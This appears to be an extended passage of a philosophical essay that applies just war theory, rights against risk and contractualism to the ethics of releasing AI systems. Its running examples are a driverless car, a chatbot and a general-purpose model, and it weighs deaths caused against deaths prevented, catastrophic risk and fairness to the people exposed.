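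Most AI releases raise only the question of wide proportionality, because the people they may harm, such as the woman in the dark coat or a pensioner defrauded with a chatbot's help, are not liable to any harm. Autonomous weapons also raise the question of narrow proportionality. Traditional just war theorists treat all enemy combatants as liable to be killed at any time, so they think only civilian deaths can make an attack disproportionate. McMahan disagrees because some soldiers on the unjust side are morally innocent and almost certain to contribute nothing significant to the war. It might be proportionate to capture such a soldier but not to kill him. A weapon that cannot take prisoners could therefore be disproportionate even if it never hit a civilian.

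### Goods that count and goods that don't

Besides saving lives, the AI driver would let passengers sleep on the way to work, make money for the developer, and help its engineers learn a lot about machine vision. Some writers on war would count all of these benefits. Hurka cites Douglas Lackey, who includes every good a war produces and holds that a war for a just cause is proportionate unless it does a great deal more harm than good.

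Hurka thinks this counts too many goods. A war might end a recession, as the Second World War ended the depression of the 1930s, but "killing cannot be justified by merely economic goods". For the same reason, he excludes faster scientific research and the pleasure of soldiers who are tired of training and want a real fight. He does count the goods in the war's just causes, such as repelling an invasion. Once there is a just cause, a few other aims can also count, such as deterring other aggressors, although they could not justify a war by themselves.

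In a later chapter, *Proportionality and Necessity* (2008), Hurka allows some economic goods to count in favour of war. If Saddam Hussein had seized Saudi Arabia as well as Kuwait and driven up the price of oil, preventing the resulting damage to the world economy would have counted, because that benefit would have come from reversing the aggression itself. A boom in the arms industry does not count because it comes only from the means of fighting.

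A product release has no just cause in this sense, but the nearest equivalent is the harm it prevents. On that reading, scientific progress counts only indirectly. If a model helps chemists find a drug, the benefit to patients the drug is likely to cure counts towards proportionality, but the chemists' satisfaction and what the developer's staff learn from running the model do not.

McMahan doubts that, when a benefit is weighed against harm to bystanders, it matters whether the benefit comes from winning a war or from fighting it. It matters more who receives the benefit and what kind of benefit it is. He imagines an attack that unavoidably destroys an empty warehouse full of weapons in a neutral country. The owners' loss counts against the attack, but their extra arms sales from the war can make up for it. An economic gain to some people is much less likely to outweigh the death or injury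 of others. Preventing a harm also tends to weigh more than a pure enhancement, such as making rich people richer. Some gains do not count at all. As McMahan notes in *Proportionality and Just Cause* (2014), an aggressor's success is good for the aggressor but does nothing to offset what the victims suffer. Likewise, the money a fraudster makes with a chatbot's help does nothing to offset the harm to the fraud's victims.

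Lives saved therefore count in full, and the developer's profit is not weighed against a pedestrian's death. It is harder to decide how to weigh convenience. The city's planners valued the travel time lost to the speed cap at $240 million a year, three times the value they gave the eight lives it saves. If convenience for some people can never outweigh the deaths of others, the planners should not have made that comparison, and the developer must install the cap.

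Taken strictly, though, this would make much of ordinary life wrong. A Sunday drive prevents no harm and carries a tiny risk of killing someone, yet hardly anyone thinks it wrong. McMahan suggests, in a chapter on the conduct of war, that a benefit equal to the harm may justify it when the same people receive both, but that the benefit must be substantially greater when they are different people. Most people who might be run over also travel by car and benefit from it, so convenience can count for something to the extent that the people at risk share in it. A pedestrian who never travels by car does not share in it, so the $240 million cannot simply be weighed against eight deaths, dollar for dollar.

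Hurka excludes far fewer harms than goods. Economic damage counts against a war even though economic growth does not count in its favour. A developer who followed this rule would have to count the lost wages of the city's taxi drivers against the AI driver, but could not count the wages of mechanics hired to maintain it in its favour. That seems lopsided, but McMahan's view would soften it, since he thinks a harm may not count if people have no right to be spared it. For example, the law frustrates a would-be child molester, but he has no right to be spared that frustration, so it does not count against the law. Taxi drivers deserve far more sympathy, but they probably have no right to be spared competition either.

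McMahan excludes missed opportunities, such as vaccines the developer could have funded, from both proportionality and necessity. He thinks proportionality covers only the effects an act causes, including the harms by others that it prevents. Oberman (2017) disagrees about war, arguing in *War and poverty* that because relieving poverty saves lives cheaply, a state's failure to do so can sometimes count against the proportionality of fighting. If the same applied to a developer, an expensive release would have to do more good than a cheap one to be proportionate. The argument seems stronger for a government than for a company whose investors would never have bought vaccines.

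### Weighing deaths caused against deaths prevented

A lesser-evil justification requires the harm prevented to be substantially greater than the harm done. One way to make this precise is to give each death that a release causes a weight *w*, while each death it prevents counts as one. The release is proportionate only if

deaths prevented ≥ *w* × deaths caused.

If the AI driver takes over all the driving, it prevents the 100 deaths that human drivers would have caused and causes 35 of its own. It passes if each death it causes counts for at most 100/35, or about 2.9, times as much as each death it prevents. If only pedestrians' deaths count, the figures are 40 and 25, and the limit falls to 1.6.

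| Driver | Highest weight it passes, all deaths | Highest weight it passes, pedestrians only |
|---|---|---|
| AI driver, ready now | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| AI driver with a speed cap | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| Better version, ready in a year | 6.7 | 4.0 |

The reason for counting only pedestrians is that occupants accepted the risk when they chose to travel by car. That reason applies both to the occupants a developer's system kills and to those it saves from being killed by human drivers, so she should count both groups or neither. Leaving out only the occupants her system kills would raise the limit to 4.

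One of McMahan's cases suggests a minimum for the weight. Soldiers with a just cause can save 20 civilians by destroying a military target, but the strike will unavoidably kill 10 others. McMahan judges the strike disproportionate, which implies a weight of more than 2. At a weight of 2.5, for example, the uncapped AI driver passes if all deaths count but fails if only pedestrians' deaths count, while the capped version passes in either case.

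That judgment rests mainly on the fact that the strike kills civilians. In a variant, the strike kills no civilians, but it kills ten enemy combatants who are also medics and would have performed life-saving operations on ten civilians the next day. The same number of civilians live and die as before, yet McMahan finds this strike proportionate. The original strike kills ten civilians, whereas this one prevents ten from being saved, and he holds that the constraint against killing people is stronger than the constraint against preventing them from being saved.

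The weight could be far higher than two. To illustrate a different point, McMahan supposes that soldiers may kill five innocent people as a side effect of saving 100, but may not kill six. That implies a weight between about 17 and 20, at which even the better version of the AI driver would fail by a wide margin. He admits that such precision is artificial, so the figure deserves little trust. Still, anyone who accepts a ratio of roughly that size for bombing has to explain why a lower one should apply to a driverless car that kills 35 people to save 100.

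### Deaths that nobody intended

We can't explain the difference by saying that the AI driver's victims die by accident, because McMahan's ten civilians also die as an unintended side effect, and their deaths still carry extra weight. Intended deaths carry even more. Suppose soldiers may kill at most five people as a side effect of saving 100. Killing five as a means of saving 100 would then be clearly disproportionate. It might be disproportionate even to save 300, though not to save 10,000.

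The developer can be nearly as sure that her fleet of cars will kill dozens of people a year as the commander is that his bomb will kill the people next to the target, although she can't name the victims. She could reply that she doesn't expect any particular car to hit anyone. This is true of each journey, but she is releasing the whole fleet.

Her best argument concerns who would otherwise have caused the deaths. The extra weight applies when someone does harm to prevent harm that others would do. If a taxi company replaces its own human drivers with the AI driver, it reduces the number of people its own cars kill, so there is much less reason to weight the new deaths more heavily than the old. The city council is in a similar position, because it licenses both human and automated drivers. The argument doesn't apply to a company that has never operated a car in the city. The council might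 then be right to license a release that this company would be wrong to make, which is odd but not contradictory, since the law permits many things that are wrong.

The AI driver's victims also differ from the civilians beside the target. The strike raises those ten people's risk of death to near certainty so that others can live. The AI driver cuts the total risk to the city's pedestrians by three eighths, and nobody knows before the release who its victims will be. If each pedestrian's risk falls, the weight should probably be much closer to one than it is for bombing.

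Misuse requires a separate adjustment because another person's choice comes between the release and the harm, as when a murderer uses a chatbot to plan a poisoning. McMahan discusses a case of this kind, in which an aggressor threatens to destroy an ally's capital if its victim keeps fighting. He rejects the view that the victim can ignore those deaths because somebody else would cause them, and he also rejects counting them as if a natural disaster would cause them. He thinks the most plausible view is that the deaths count but at a discount. The poisoner's victim would then weigh somewhat less against releasing the chatbot than a pedestrian killed by a braking failure weighs against releasing the AI driver, since no person's choice comes between the developer and that failure.

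### A small chance of a million deaths

The AI driver's toll would be fairly steady from year to year, but a general-purpose model could present a very different risk. Suppose releasing one would help doctors save 300 lives but carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping someone start an epidemic that kills a million people. In practice that probability would be open to serious doubt, but this example assumes for now that it is reliable. The expected number of deaths is then 100, so by expected value the epidemic risk is as bad as killing 100 people for certain. The release is proportionate for any weight up to three.

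The case for judging by expected value is that a death is no worse for the person who dies when a million others die too. A developer who refuses to release this model avoids 100 expected deaths but fails to save 300 lives. If she and others made the same choice often enough, more people would die than if they had judged by expected value.

Expected value is also less permissive than its critics sometimes suppose. Human extinction would kill about eight billion people, so even a 1 in 10 million chance of it amounts to 800 expected deaths. That is more than the 300 lives this model saves, even without counting the generations who would never be born. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites the legal scholar John McGinnis, who opposes regulating AI for existential risk now because AI's benefits are certain and experts do not agree that the risk exists. Someone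 applying expected value would still have to estimate the chance of extinction and multiply it by the number of deaths.

One argument for more caution is that a million deaths in one epidemic do more damage than a million spread over decades, because hospitals fail and governments may fall. That extra damage should be counted, and an expected-value calculation can include it by using a higher estimate of harm. The deeper disagreement is whether a developer may give the worst outcome extra weight even after counting all its harm.

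Druzin and colleagues argue from the right to life. The UN's Human Rights Committee treats a killing as arbitrary when it has no basis in law, is out of proportion to its aim, and is unnecessary because less harmful means were available. States may develop AI for legitimate aims such as medical research or national defence. But Druzin and colleagues say no such aim could justify it if humanity lost control of the technology and died out as a result.

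It is hard to deny that extinction would be disproportionate to any benefit, but the developer is choosing a chance of extinction rather than extinction itself. No benefit to a city's drivers could justify a crash that killed everyone in the city, yet that doesn't rule out every car with a minute chance of causing one. If any chance of extinction were disproportionate, no benefit could justify a release that carried one, even if the release made extinction from another cause much less likely.

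Druzin and colleagues move from the outcome to the risk by relying on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying measures against serious or irreversible damage. They cite Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of strong versions of the principle, who accepts a large margin of safety where a catastrophe is possible and nobody can assign it a probability. This gives regulators a good reason to act before the science is settled, but it helps little with the model above, whose probability is known. In addition, the duty they describe falls on states, which must supervise private companies. Human rights law does not yet bind the companies directly.

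The Czechoslovak case shows that a mere chance of vast harm can make an act disproportionate, but not how large that chance has to be. Nuclear war between the superpowers was a real possibility in 1968 and could have killed hundreds of millions of people, so NATO's restraint makes sense whether we judge by expected value or take a more cautious view.

### Thoma's moral proxy problem

Whether extra caution is reasonable may depend on who is making the choice and how many similar choices they control. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, starts from the idea that a machine that is not morally responsible acts as a moral proxy for a human. It is often unclear which human. A driverless car could be a proxy for what Thoma calls a low-level agent, such as the owner who would otherwise have been driving, or for a high-level agent, such as the designer or regulator who decides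 how thousands of cars will behave.

Thoma argues that this makes a practical difference once the choices involve risk. Without risk, one might expect a manoeuvre that is right for one driver to be right for all of them. Even then, drivers whose choices affect one another may prefer a common rule. Everyone might choose a selfish setting for their own car, for instance, but be better off if the law required a considerate one.

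Engineers usually give an artificial agent a scoring rule for outcomes and then program or train it to get the highest expected score. This makes it risk-neutral, so it will always accept a wider spread of outcomes for a slightly better average. Many people, by contrast, would take £100 for certain over a 50% chance of £300. This choice can still maximise expected value, because the first £100 may be worth more to them than the next £200. That explanation does not work for lives if the third person saved matters as much as the first.

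Thoma imagines an automated rescue centre that can send its team to only one of two accidents. At Accident 1, the team is certain to save one person. At Accident 2, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. A risk-neutral centre always chooses Accident 2, because that saves 1.5 lives on average. Thoma thinks many people would choose Accident 1 and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. Her point is even clearer if the chance of saving three people is only 34%, because a risk-neutral centre would still choose Accident 2 for an average only slightly above one life.

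The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory that allows this kind of caution. A simple version squares the chance of the better outcome before multiplying it by how much better that outcome is. The 50% chance of saving three people then counts as 0.25 × 3, or 0.75 lives, which is worse than saving one for certain. The 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths counts as about 200 deaths instead of 100, so the general-purpose model would pass only for weights up to 1.5.

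Now suppose one designer must set a single policy for 100 such emergencies, each independent of the others. Always choosing Accident 1 saves exactly 100 people. Always choosing Accident 2 saves 150 on average, and the chance that it saves fewer than 100 is below 0.5%. Always choosing the certain rescue now looks unreasonable, because it will almost certainly leave more people dead.

In Thoma's second case, a driverless car approaches someone stumbling at the roadside. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Many drivers would stay in lane to rule out killing two. But over 100,000 independent cases, staying in lane kills 300 people on average, while changing lanes kills 200 on average and has less than a 1% chance of killing more than 250.

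A cautious driver and a risk-neutral designer can therefore disagree about the same manoeuvre and both be reasonable, but the car can follow only one of them. A common rule would not satisfy everyone, as it could in a coordination problem. The designer's policy doesn't change the odds in each encounter, so a cautious driver has no reason to welcome it.

Thoma thinks both solutions have drawbacks. If the car acts for its owner, it should come with adjustable risk settings or, where the owner's attitude is unknown, the most cautious setting a reasonable person might choose. The designer then knowingly accepts more deaths overall. If the car acts for the designer or regulator, fewer people die, but companies and governments take over decisions that individuals used to make, and owners have to live with crashes caused by choices they would have rejected. Sharing responsibility doesn't remove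 the difficulty, because it seems equally unfair to blame a designer for the extra deaths that come from respecting owners' caution and to blame an owner for a risk that makes sense only across a whole fleet.

The high-level view seems right for the decision to release the AI driver, because the developer is fixing millions of choices at once. She should be close to risk-neutral about ordinary crashes, which happen one or two at a time and largely independently.

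The argument for neutrality depends on that independence. If all 100 rescues at Accident 2 rely on the same model of helicopter, which is either fit to fly or not, then always choosing Accident 2 has a 50% chance of saving 300 people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Although the designer controls 100 choices, she faces the same gamble as a single rescuer on a larger scale, and she has no better reason to be neutral about it. Cars that share software can fail together in this way, for example after a faulty update.

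The general-purpose model is also a gamble of this sort, and nobody will release enough models like it for the results to average out. If a regulator approved 100 of them, with independent risks, the chance that at least one caused its epidemic would be only about 1%. In the other 99% of cases, refusing them all would let 30,000 people die and prevent nothing. Refusal, like always choosing Accident 1, is therefore almost certain to leave more people dead. But when the bolder rescue policy does worse than the cautious one, it usually saves only a few fewer people. If one of the approved models causes its epidemic, a million people die, more than 30 times as many as all 100 models save. A regulator who refuses them all therefore avoids a real chance of disaster, whereas the over-cautious designer gives up about 50 lives and avoids almost nothing.

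## What the people exposed to the risk can object to

A regulator can judge a release by its total effects, but each pedestrian has her own life at stake. A woman who walks everywhere and never travels by car can accept that the AI driver would save 65 lives a year and still ask why anyone may expose her to the risk it poses. Premise 3 requires the developer to justify that exposure to her in particular.

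Total expected harm can hide how a risk is distributed among individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares exposing one person to a 0.9 chance of death with exposing each of 100 people to a 0.01 chance. The first option has 0.9 expected deaths and the second has 1, so anyone who only minimises expected deaths must choose the first. Many people would call that unfair, because one person would very probably die while the others would face no risk.

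### The right against risk and the problem of paralysis

The pedestrian might say that she has a right not to be put in danger. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, starts with a case that makes such a right plausible. A man plays Russian roulette on a sleeping man. The chamber is empty and the sleeper never finds out. Nobody is harmed, yet a passer-by could justifiably have used force to stop the man, and the state could justifiably punish him, which suggests that he infringed a right.

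An absolute right against every risk would rule out ordinary driving, as Nozick saw, and even making toast, which could start a fire that kills a neighbour. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. Such a right would forbid both AI drivers and the human drivers they replace, so pedestrians can't use it to argue for keeping human drivers.

One repair is to limit the right to risks above a certain size. Nozick could not find a credible limit, and Smith shows that any limit would cause problems. Suppose the limit is 1 in 500,000. A man picks at random from 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, only one of which holds a single bullet, and fires at the sleeper. The chance that the sleeper dies is 1 in 600,000, which is below the limit, so the man has infringed no right, though his act is still outrageous.

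Smith takes another case from the philosopher David McCarthy. A man can dump a poisonous chemical in a pond, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of harming his one neighbour, or in a river, with a 1 in 1 million chance of harming each of a million people downstream. If the threshold lies between those two probabilities, only dumping in the pond infringes anyone's right. But if the risks are independent, dumping in the river has about a 63% chance of harming at least one person. Its expected number of victims is also 1,000 times higher. A threshold therefore favours whoever spreads a danger most widely, as a company with millions of customers routinely does.

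McCarthy prefers to keep the right against every risk and let people override it when they have a good enough reason. Smith objects that this makes rights too easy to override, since wanting toast would be reason enough. Some philosophers add that anyone who overrides the right owes compensation. If she owes it for the exposure itself, a toast-maker who imposes a one-in-a-billion chance of death on a neighbour owes him about a cent, at the $10 million that the city's planners put on a life. Calculating and making such payments for every journey and every slice of toast would stop ordinary life almost as effectively as a ban. If she owes it only when somebody gets hurt, the sleeper who comes through the roulette unharmed is owed nothing, and the payment seems to be for the injury rather than the risk.

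Smith's own solution redefines a "high risk" as a harm that would be a normal result of the action, one that needs no special explanation. If a toaster burns a house down, people look for a special explanation, such as a faulty wire. If the sleeper is shot, no special explanation is needed, because the bullet had to be somewhere, however many revolvers there were. On this definition, the roulette infringes a right but making toast doesn't.

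On Smith's account, releasing some AI systems would probably infringe people's rights, and the developer would need a stronger justification than someone needs for using a toaster. If a self-driving car kills a pedestrian because its brakes failed, the death needs an explanation, like the toaster fire. A death caused by the car's vision software misreading a dark coat may not need one, if the engineers already know that the software gets one image in so many million wrong and expect to find no further cause. A chatbot that chooses its words partly at random, and recommends a fatal dose once in 10 million conversations, is even more like the revolvers.

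His account also implies that dumping the chemical might infringe nobody's right if fences and trespass laws normally keep people away from the river, because any poisoning would then be abnormal. This holds even if enough people climb the fence to keep the chance of a poisoning at 63%. Many people will dislike this result.

### Hansson's fair system of risks

Hansson proposes that others may override a person's right against risk when the exposure is part of a fair system that works to her advantage. The proposal starts from the exchange of risks. A driver may expose her neighbour to some risk because he may drive too and expose her to the same risk. People in modern societies exchange many different risks and benefits, so the two sides need not exchange the same kind. A fair system may also have to remove or compensate for inequalities caused by disease and disability.

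The city has 800,000 residents. If they all walk and ride about as much as each other, each has a 1 in 8,000 risk of dying on the roads each year, and the AI driver would lower that to about 1 in 23,000. The woman who never travels by car benefits less. She doesn't gain the chance to sleep on the way to work, but if she walks about as much as other people, her yearly risk falls from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 32,000. On these figures, the developer can truthfully tell her that the release makes her safer.

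Hansson's proposal depends heavily on how much the "system" includes. The lamp-seller's neighbours benefit from electricity, medicine and the free sale of household goods, so if the system is the whole economy, the seller could claim that his leaking lamps are part of a system that works to their advantage. A narrower test asks whether each exposed person is better off under a rule that allows this kind of risk than under a rule that forbids it. The lamp fails this test, because the neighbours would lose nothing if nobody sold it. But judging each car journey separately would be too narrow. A pedestrian gains nothing from one stranger's Sunday drive, so we would again have to forbid ordinary activities. "Automated driving in this city" seems about the right scope, though I doubt that any formula would identify it.

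### Judging before or after the outcome is known

Contractualism offers a more exact way to test whether a risk is justifiable to each person. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it violates any principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf, which means that small complaints cannot add up to outweigh a large one. It is also unreasonable to reject a principle if every alternative would burden somebody else much more. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) gives the example of killing one man, Bob, to spare ten million people slight discomfort. Killing Bob is wrong because he would lose his life and nobody else stands to lose much.

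It is less clear what someone exposed to a risk can object to. Ex ante contractualists consider each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, and give a possible injury less weight the less likely it is. Ex post contractualists consider how people can be expected to fare in the end, and give the expected victim's injury full weight even if nobody yet knows who she will be.

Endörfer compares the two views using air travel. Parts occasionally fall off aeroplanes and injure people on the ground, some of whom never fly. On the ex ante view, each person on the ground can complain only about a tiny chance of injury, which is a weaker complaint than a traveller's about losing air travel. On the ex post view, somebody will almost certainly be badly hurt, and that person's complaint is stronger than any traveller's. Critics say that ex post contractualism would therefore forbid many ordinary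 activities, much as an absolute right against risk would.

In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) defends the ex ante view with a case in which a virus will kill a million children unless doctors choose one of three vaccines. Rüger (2018) examines this case in detail in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*.

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of no protection, so about 1,000 die.
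- Vaccine 3 saves 999,000 children unharmed and is certain to fail for 1,000 others, whom the doctors can already name.

Frick prefers Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 1, but Vaccine 1 to Vaccine 3. His main argument considers a single child, whom Rüger calls Ann. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, then Vaccine 1 gives Ann 8 and Vaccine 2 gives her an expected 9.99. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose Vaccine 2, and the same is true of every other child. Doctors who choose Vaccine 2 can therefore tell every family, including the bereaved ones, that they did what was best for that child on the evidence they had. Doctors who choose Vaccine 3 cannot say this to the 1,000 families they could have named in advance.

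An ex post contractualist chooses Vaccine 1 over the other two, because death is worse than a paralysed leg. According to Rüger, Scanlon used to reason this way but has since changed his mind, crediting an earlier version of Frick's article. *The Luckless and the Doomed* argues that the ex post view survives the recent criticisms.

The AI driver is easier to justify on the ex post view than air travel is, because people die whether or not the developer releases it. The woman in the dark coat has a complaint against the release, but someone a human driver would kill has an equally strong complaint against holding it back. A contractualist who breaks such ties by counting the people on each side will favour the release. The dispute between the ex ante and ex post views matters far more for products whose absence kills nobody. If a chatbot only entertains people but will lead a few of them to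 their deaths, an ex post contractualist has to forbid it, while an ex ante contractualist may allow it.

### Small risks over many uses

Suppose that each conversation with a chatbot has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a death. A user could reasonably ignore a risk of that size. But over 100 million independent conversations, the expected number of deaths is 10, and the chance of at least one death is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^100,000,000, or about 99.995%. So the developer can be practically certain that the chatbot will kill somebody, even though each user knows only that it might conceivably kill her.

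On the ex ante view, the number of other users makes no difference to any one user's complaint. On the ex post view, that number can be decisive, because with enough users a death becomes foreseeable. Endörfer counts a harm as foreseeable when each of *n* people faces roughly a 1/*n* chance of it. He also says that at least one injury is then nearly certain, but the chance is only about 63%. Each person's risk would have to be about three times higher for that chance to reach 95%.

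The result also depends on what counts as one release. If the developer offered the chatbot in 100 regions, with a million conversations in each, the chance of a death in any one region would be only about 9.5%. It would be absurd if dividing up the launch made the deaths unforeseeable, so an ex post contractualist has to judge the whole practice of offering the chatbot, which is how Endörfer frames the test.

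The problem is harder when the risks are not independent. The general-purpose model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting an epidemic that would kill a million people. That is 100 expected deaths, ten times as many as from the chatbot, which is sure to kill about ten people. But the epidemic will probably never happen, so its deaths are not foreseeable on Endörfer's definition, and he allows that ex post contractualists might discount such harms. They could then object more strongly to the chatbot than to the general-purpose model.

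### Simpson and Müller's argument about weapons

Simpson and Müller ask what the people exposed to autonomous weapons could reasonably accept. Their argument uses the idea of a tolerance level, which is how reliable an engineered system has to be. A bridge might have to stand for 100 years, in temperatures from −20°C to 50°C, under vehicles of up to five tons. Whoever sets the level has to balance the cost of building to that standard against the value of the bridge, the expected harm from its failures, and how the costs and harm are distributed among people. For an autonomous weapon, the level also limits how often it may attack the wrong people. The limit might be one non-combatant attacked for every 100 combatants.

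Simpson and Müller begin with the case for a strict tolerance level, which allows no failures at all. The non-combatants of country A never agreed to face country B's robots. The risk is new to them and lethal, and they appear to get nothing in return. By sending robots, country B also spares its own soldiers and shifts the danger onto A's civilians. Simpson and Müller compare this to a version of *The Wind in the Willows* in which only toads have cars, and the rats, moles and badgers risk being run over without gaining anything from the toads' driving.

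The principle behind this objection is the Precaution Thesis from Lenman's *Contractualism and risk imposition* (2008). Under this thesis, anyone who imposes a risk must take all reasonable precautions and aim them at the safety of each person affected, not just at lowering the total risk, so that each person has reason to accept the result. To illustrate it, Lenman imagines 20 million people who each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying if nobody intervenes. He compares policies E and F, and Simpson and Müller add G and H.

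| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1 in 500,000 for all 20 million | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for all 20 million | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for all 20 million | 10 |

Policy F causes nine fewer deaths than E, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as they would be with no intervention. An ex ante contractualist can say that these people may reject F because, compared with no intervention, it adds eight in a million to each of their risks and takes only about two in a million off the risk of each person who gains. If robots treat A's civilians as F treats those million people, the Precaution Thesis rules out any robot that sometimes kills civilians by mistake.

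Simpson and Müller reply that this uses the wrong baseline. A's civilians are already at war, so the relevant comparison is between their risk of unjust death from an all-human force (r1) and their risk from a force that includes robots (r2). If r2 is lower than r1, the robots make A's civilians safer. Similarly, a dam above a valley that often floods might burst, which is a new danger to the villagers, but they are better off with the dam if it is less likely to drown them than the floods were.

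When r2 is below r1, using the robots resembles policy G. The risk to B's soldiers disappears, the risk to A's civilians falls, and nobody is worse off. Policy H would be fairer because it spreads the same ten expected deaths evenly, and the Precaution Thesis would require it if it were available. Simpson and Müller think it isn't, because the technology can take soldiers out of danger but not civilians. Rejecting G anyway would mean refusing to protect some people because nobody can protect them all, and the same reasoning would have ruled out rescues like Oskar Schindler's.

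Simpson and Müller conclude that the tolerance level need not be strict, but that the robots must pose less risk to non-combatants than all-human forces would, and that this risk must be as low as is technologically feasible. A state therefore may not use robots that protect its own soldiers by raising the risk to enemy civilians. Experts disagree about whether robots will be safer for civilians than soldiers are. Simpson and Müller are most confident that robots will be safer in places where civilians rarely go, such as the deep sea, space and the sky during air-to-air combat.

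The claim that nothing like policy H is available seems hasty. B could send soldiers close enough to check each target before a robot fires. This would make the civilians safer and the soldiers less safe, which is roughly the difference between H and G. If B keeps its soldiers at home, the lack of an option like H is partly B's choice and not just a result of the technology.

The feasibility condition is also hard to apply. The AI driver poses less risk to pedestrians than human drivers do, but a speed cap is technologically feasible, so the uncapped version fails the condition however burdensome the cap would be. That fits poorly with Simpson and Müller's definition of the tolerance level, which takes the cost of design into account. Taken literally, the condition would also require a weapon that never fires, since that poses the lowest feasible risk. "Feasible" presumably means achievable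 without defeating the system's purpose or imposing an unreasonable burden, but then people can still dispute whether the cap is feasible.

### When the baseline is itself unjust

Country B is responsible for both r1 and r2, whereas nobody is to blame for a flood. If B's war is unjust, using robots may spare many people its soldiers would have killed, but B cannot justify the remaining deaths by saying it would otherwise have done worse. Similarly, a burglar who brings a club instead of a gun is less dangerous, but the people he clubs have no less reason to complain.

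The baseline can also be unjust in a just war. Suppose B's careless soldiers kill 200 civilians a month, careful soldiers would kill 50, and the safest robots anyone can build would kill 100. The robots pose less risk than B's actual soldiers and as little as technology allows, so they satisfy both of Simpson and Müller's conditions. A's civilians can object that B owed them careful soldiers. The robots should therefore be compared with a human force that takes due care, at least when the state could field one.

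Suppose that drunk or speeding drivers cause 15 of the city's 40 pedestrian deaths a year and that the police could easily stop them. If they did, human drivers would kill 25 pedestrians a year, the same number as the uncapped AI driver. The council cannot count those 15 lives in favour of the release, because it can save them anyway. A developer with no influence over the police may count them, because those people will die without the release. For the same reason, the tramway was an alternative for the council but not for the developer.

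Comparing r1 with r2 also assumes that the war will happen either way. Suppose robots halve a civilian's risk of dying in a war, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, but raise the chance of war from 20% to 60% because leaders no longer fear losing soldiers. Her overall risk rises from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 3,300. Simpson and Müller treat readiness to go to war as a separate worry, but it seems better to include it in the comparison, because A's civilians care about their overall chance of being killed, not just their chance once a war has begun.

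### When the total falls but one group's risk rises

A variant of the AI driver kills 5 occupants and 45 pedestrians a year. It halves the total number of deaths, from 100 to 50, but kills five more pedestrians than human drivers do. If every resident did the same amount of walking and riding, each person's overall risk would still halve. But if a tenth of the residents never travel by car and everyone walks about the same amount, those 80,000 people face more danger and get no benefit.

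The variant is impermissible by Simpson and Müller's standard because it poses more risk to pedestrians than human drivers do. An ex ante contractualist might disagree. The release raises the yearly risk of each person who never travels by car by about six in a million and lowers everyone else's by about 70 in a million, even after counting the extra danger they face when walking. The people who lost under policy F had the stronger complaints, but here, the people who gain from the release would have a complaint against holding the variant back that is about eleven times as strong as the complaint non-travelers have against releasing it.

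The ex ante verdict seems too easy on the developer, who would be endangering some people to protect others. A bystander can object to being used this way even if she would lose less than the others would gain. A lesser-evil justification gives extra weight to harm caused, which could support her objection. But a rule that no one's risk may ever rise is too strict, because it would stop a city from moving an ambulance station to where it could save far more people. A sensible demand is that the developer first try to undo the loss, perhaps by paying for enough raised crossings to leave pedestrians no worse off than before. If the developer can afford this, people who never travel by car can reasonably reject a release without the crossings.

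A group's risk can also rise while the average risk falls. Simpson and Müller think robots could be useful in Syria, among other places, where the Islamic State group mounted guns on pick-up trucks and robots could be built to attack only those trucks. Suppose a region has a million civilians, 10,000 of whom drive pick-ups for ordinary reasons. Soldiers would kill 100 civilians, at random. Robots would kill 50, but 40 of them would be pick-up drivers carrying pipes or ladders that the robots mistook for guns. The average risk halves, so r2 is below r1 for civilians as a whole, but the risk to a pick-up driver rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 250. Since the Precaution Thesis is about each person, r1 and r2 have to be compared separately for every group that can be identified.

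### Different victims

Even a release that lowers everyone's risk changes who dies. On the city's figures, a person killed by the AI driver would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of dying on the roads that year under human driving, so nearly all of the 35 people it kills would have survived the year without it. The "65 lives saved" is a net figure, in which 100 people are saved and 35 others are killed.

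The people spared may also have a weaker claim to protection than the people killed. Suppose that 20 of the 60 occupants who die under human driving are drunk drivers who caused their own crashes. Their lives still count, but if the proportionality test compares only innocent deaths, the AI driver prevents 80 and causes 35, and the highest weight at which it passes falls from 2.9 to 2.3.

The family of the woman in the dark coat can truthfully say that she would be alive if the developer had waited. That alone does not show that the developer wronged her, because if the developer had waited, the family of anyone who died during the wait could say that an earlier release would have saved them. Her complaint is stronger if her own risk was unusually low before the release. Perhaps she always caught a driver's eye before stepping into the road. That habit protected her from human drivers but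 not from software, so her risk may have risen even though the average pedestrian's fell.

Some of these differences will be unknown at release. Suppose the AI driver often misreads people with a particular way of walking, and that this accounts for 10 of the 25 pedestrian deaths. If 1,000 residents walk that way, each has a 1 in 100 chance of being killed in a year, 200 times the risk from human drivers. Until someone discovers the fault, each of them appears to face the same 1 in 32,000 risk as everyone else, so the release looks justifiable to them all on the ex ante view.

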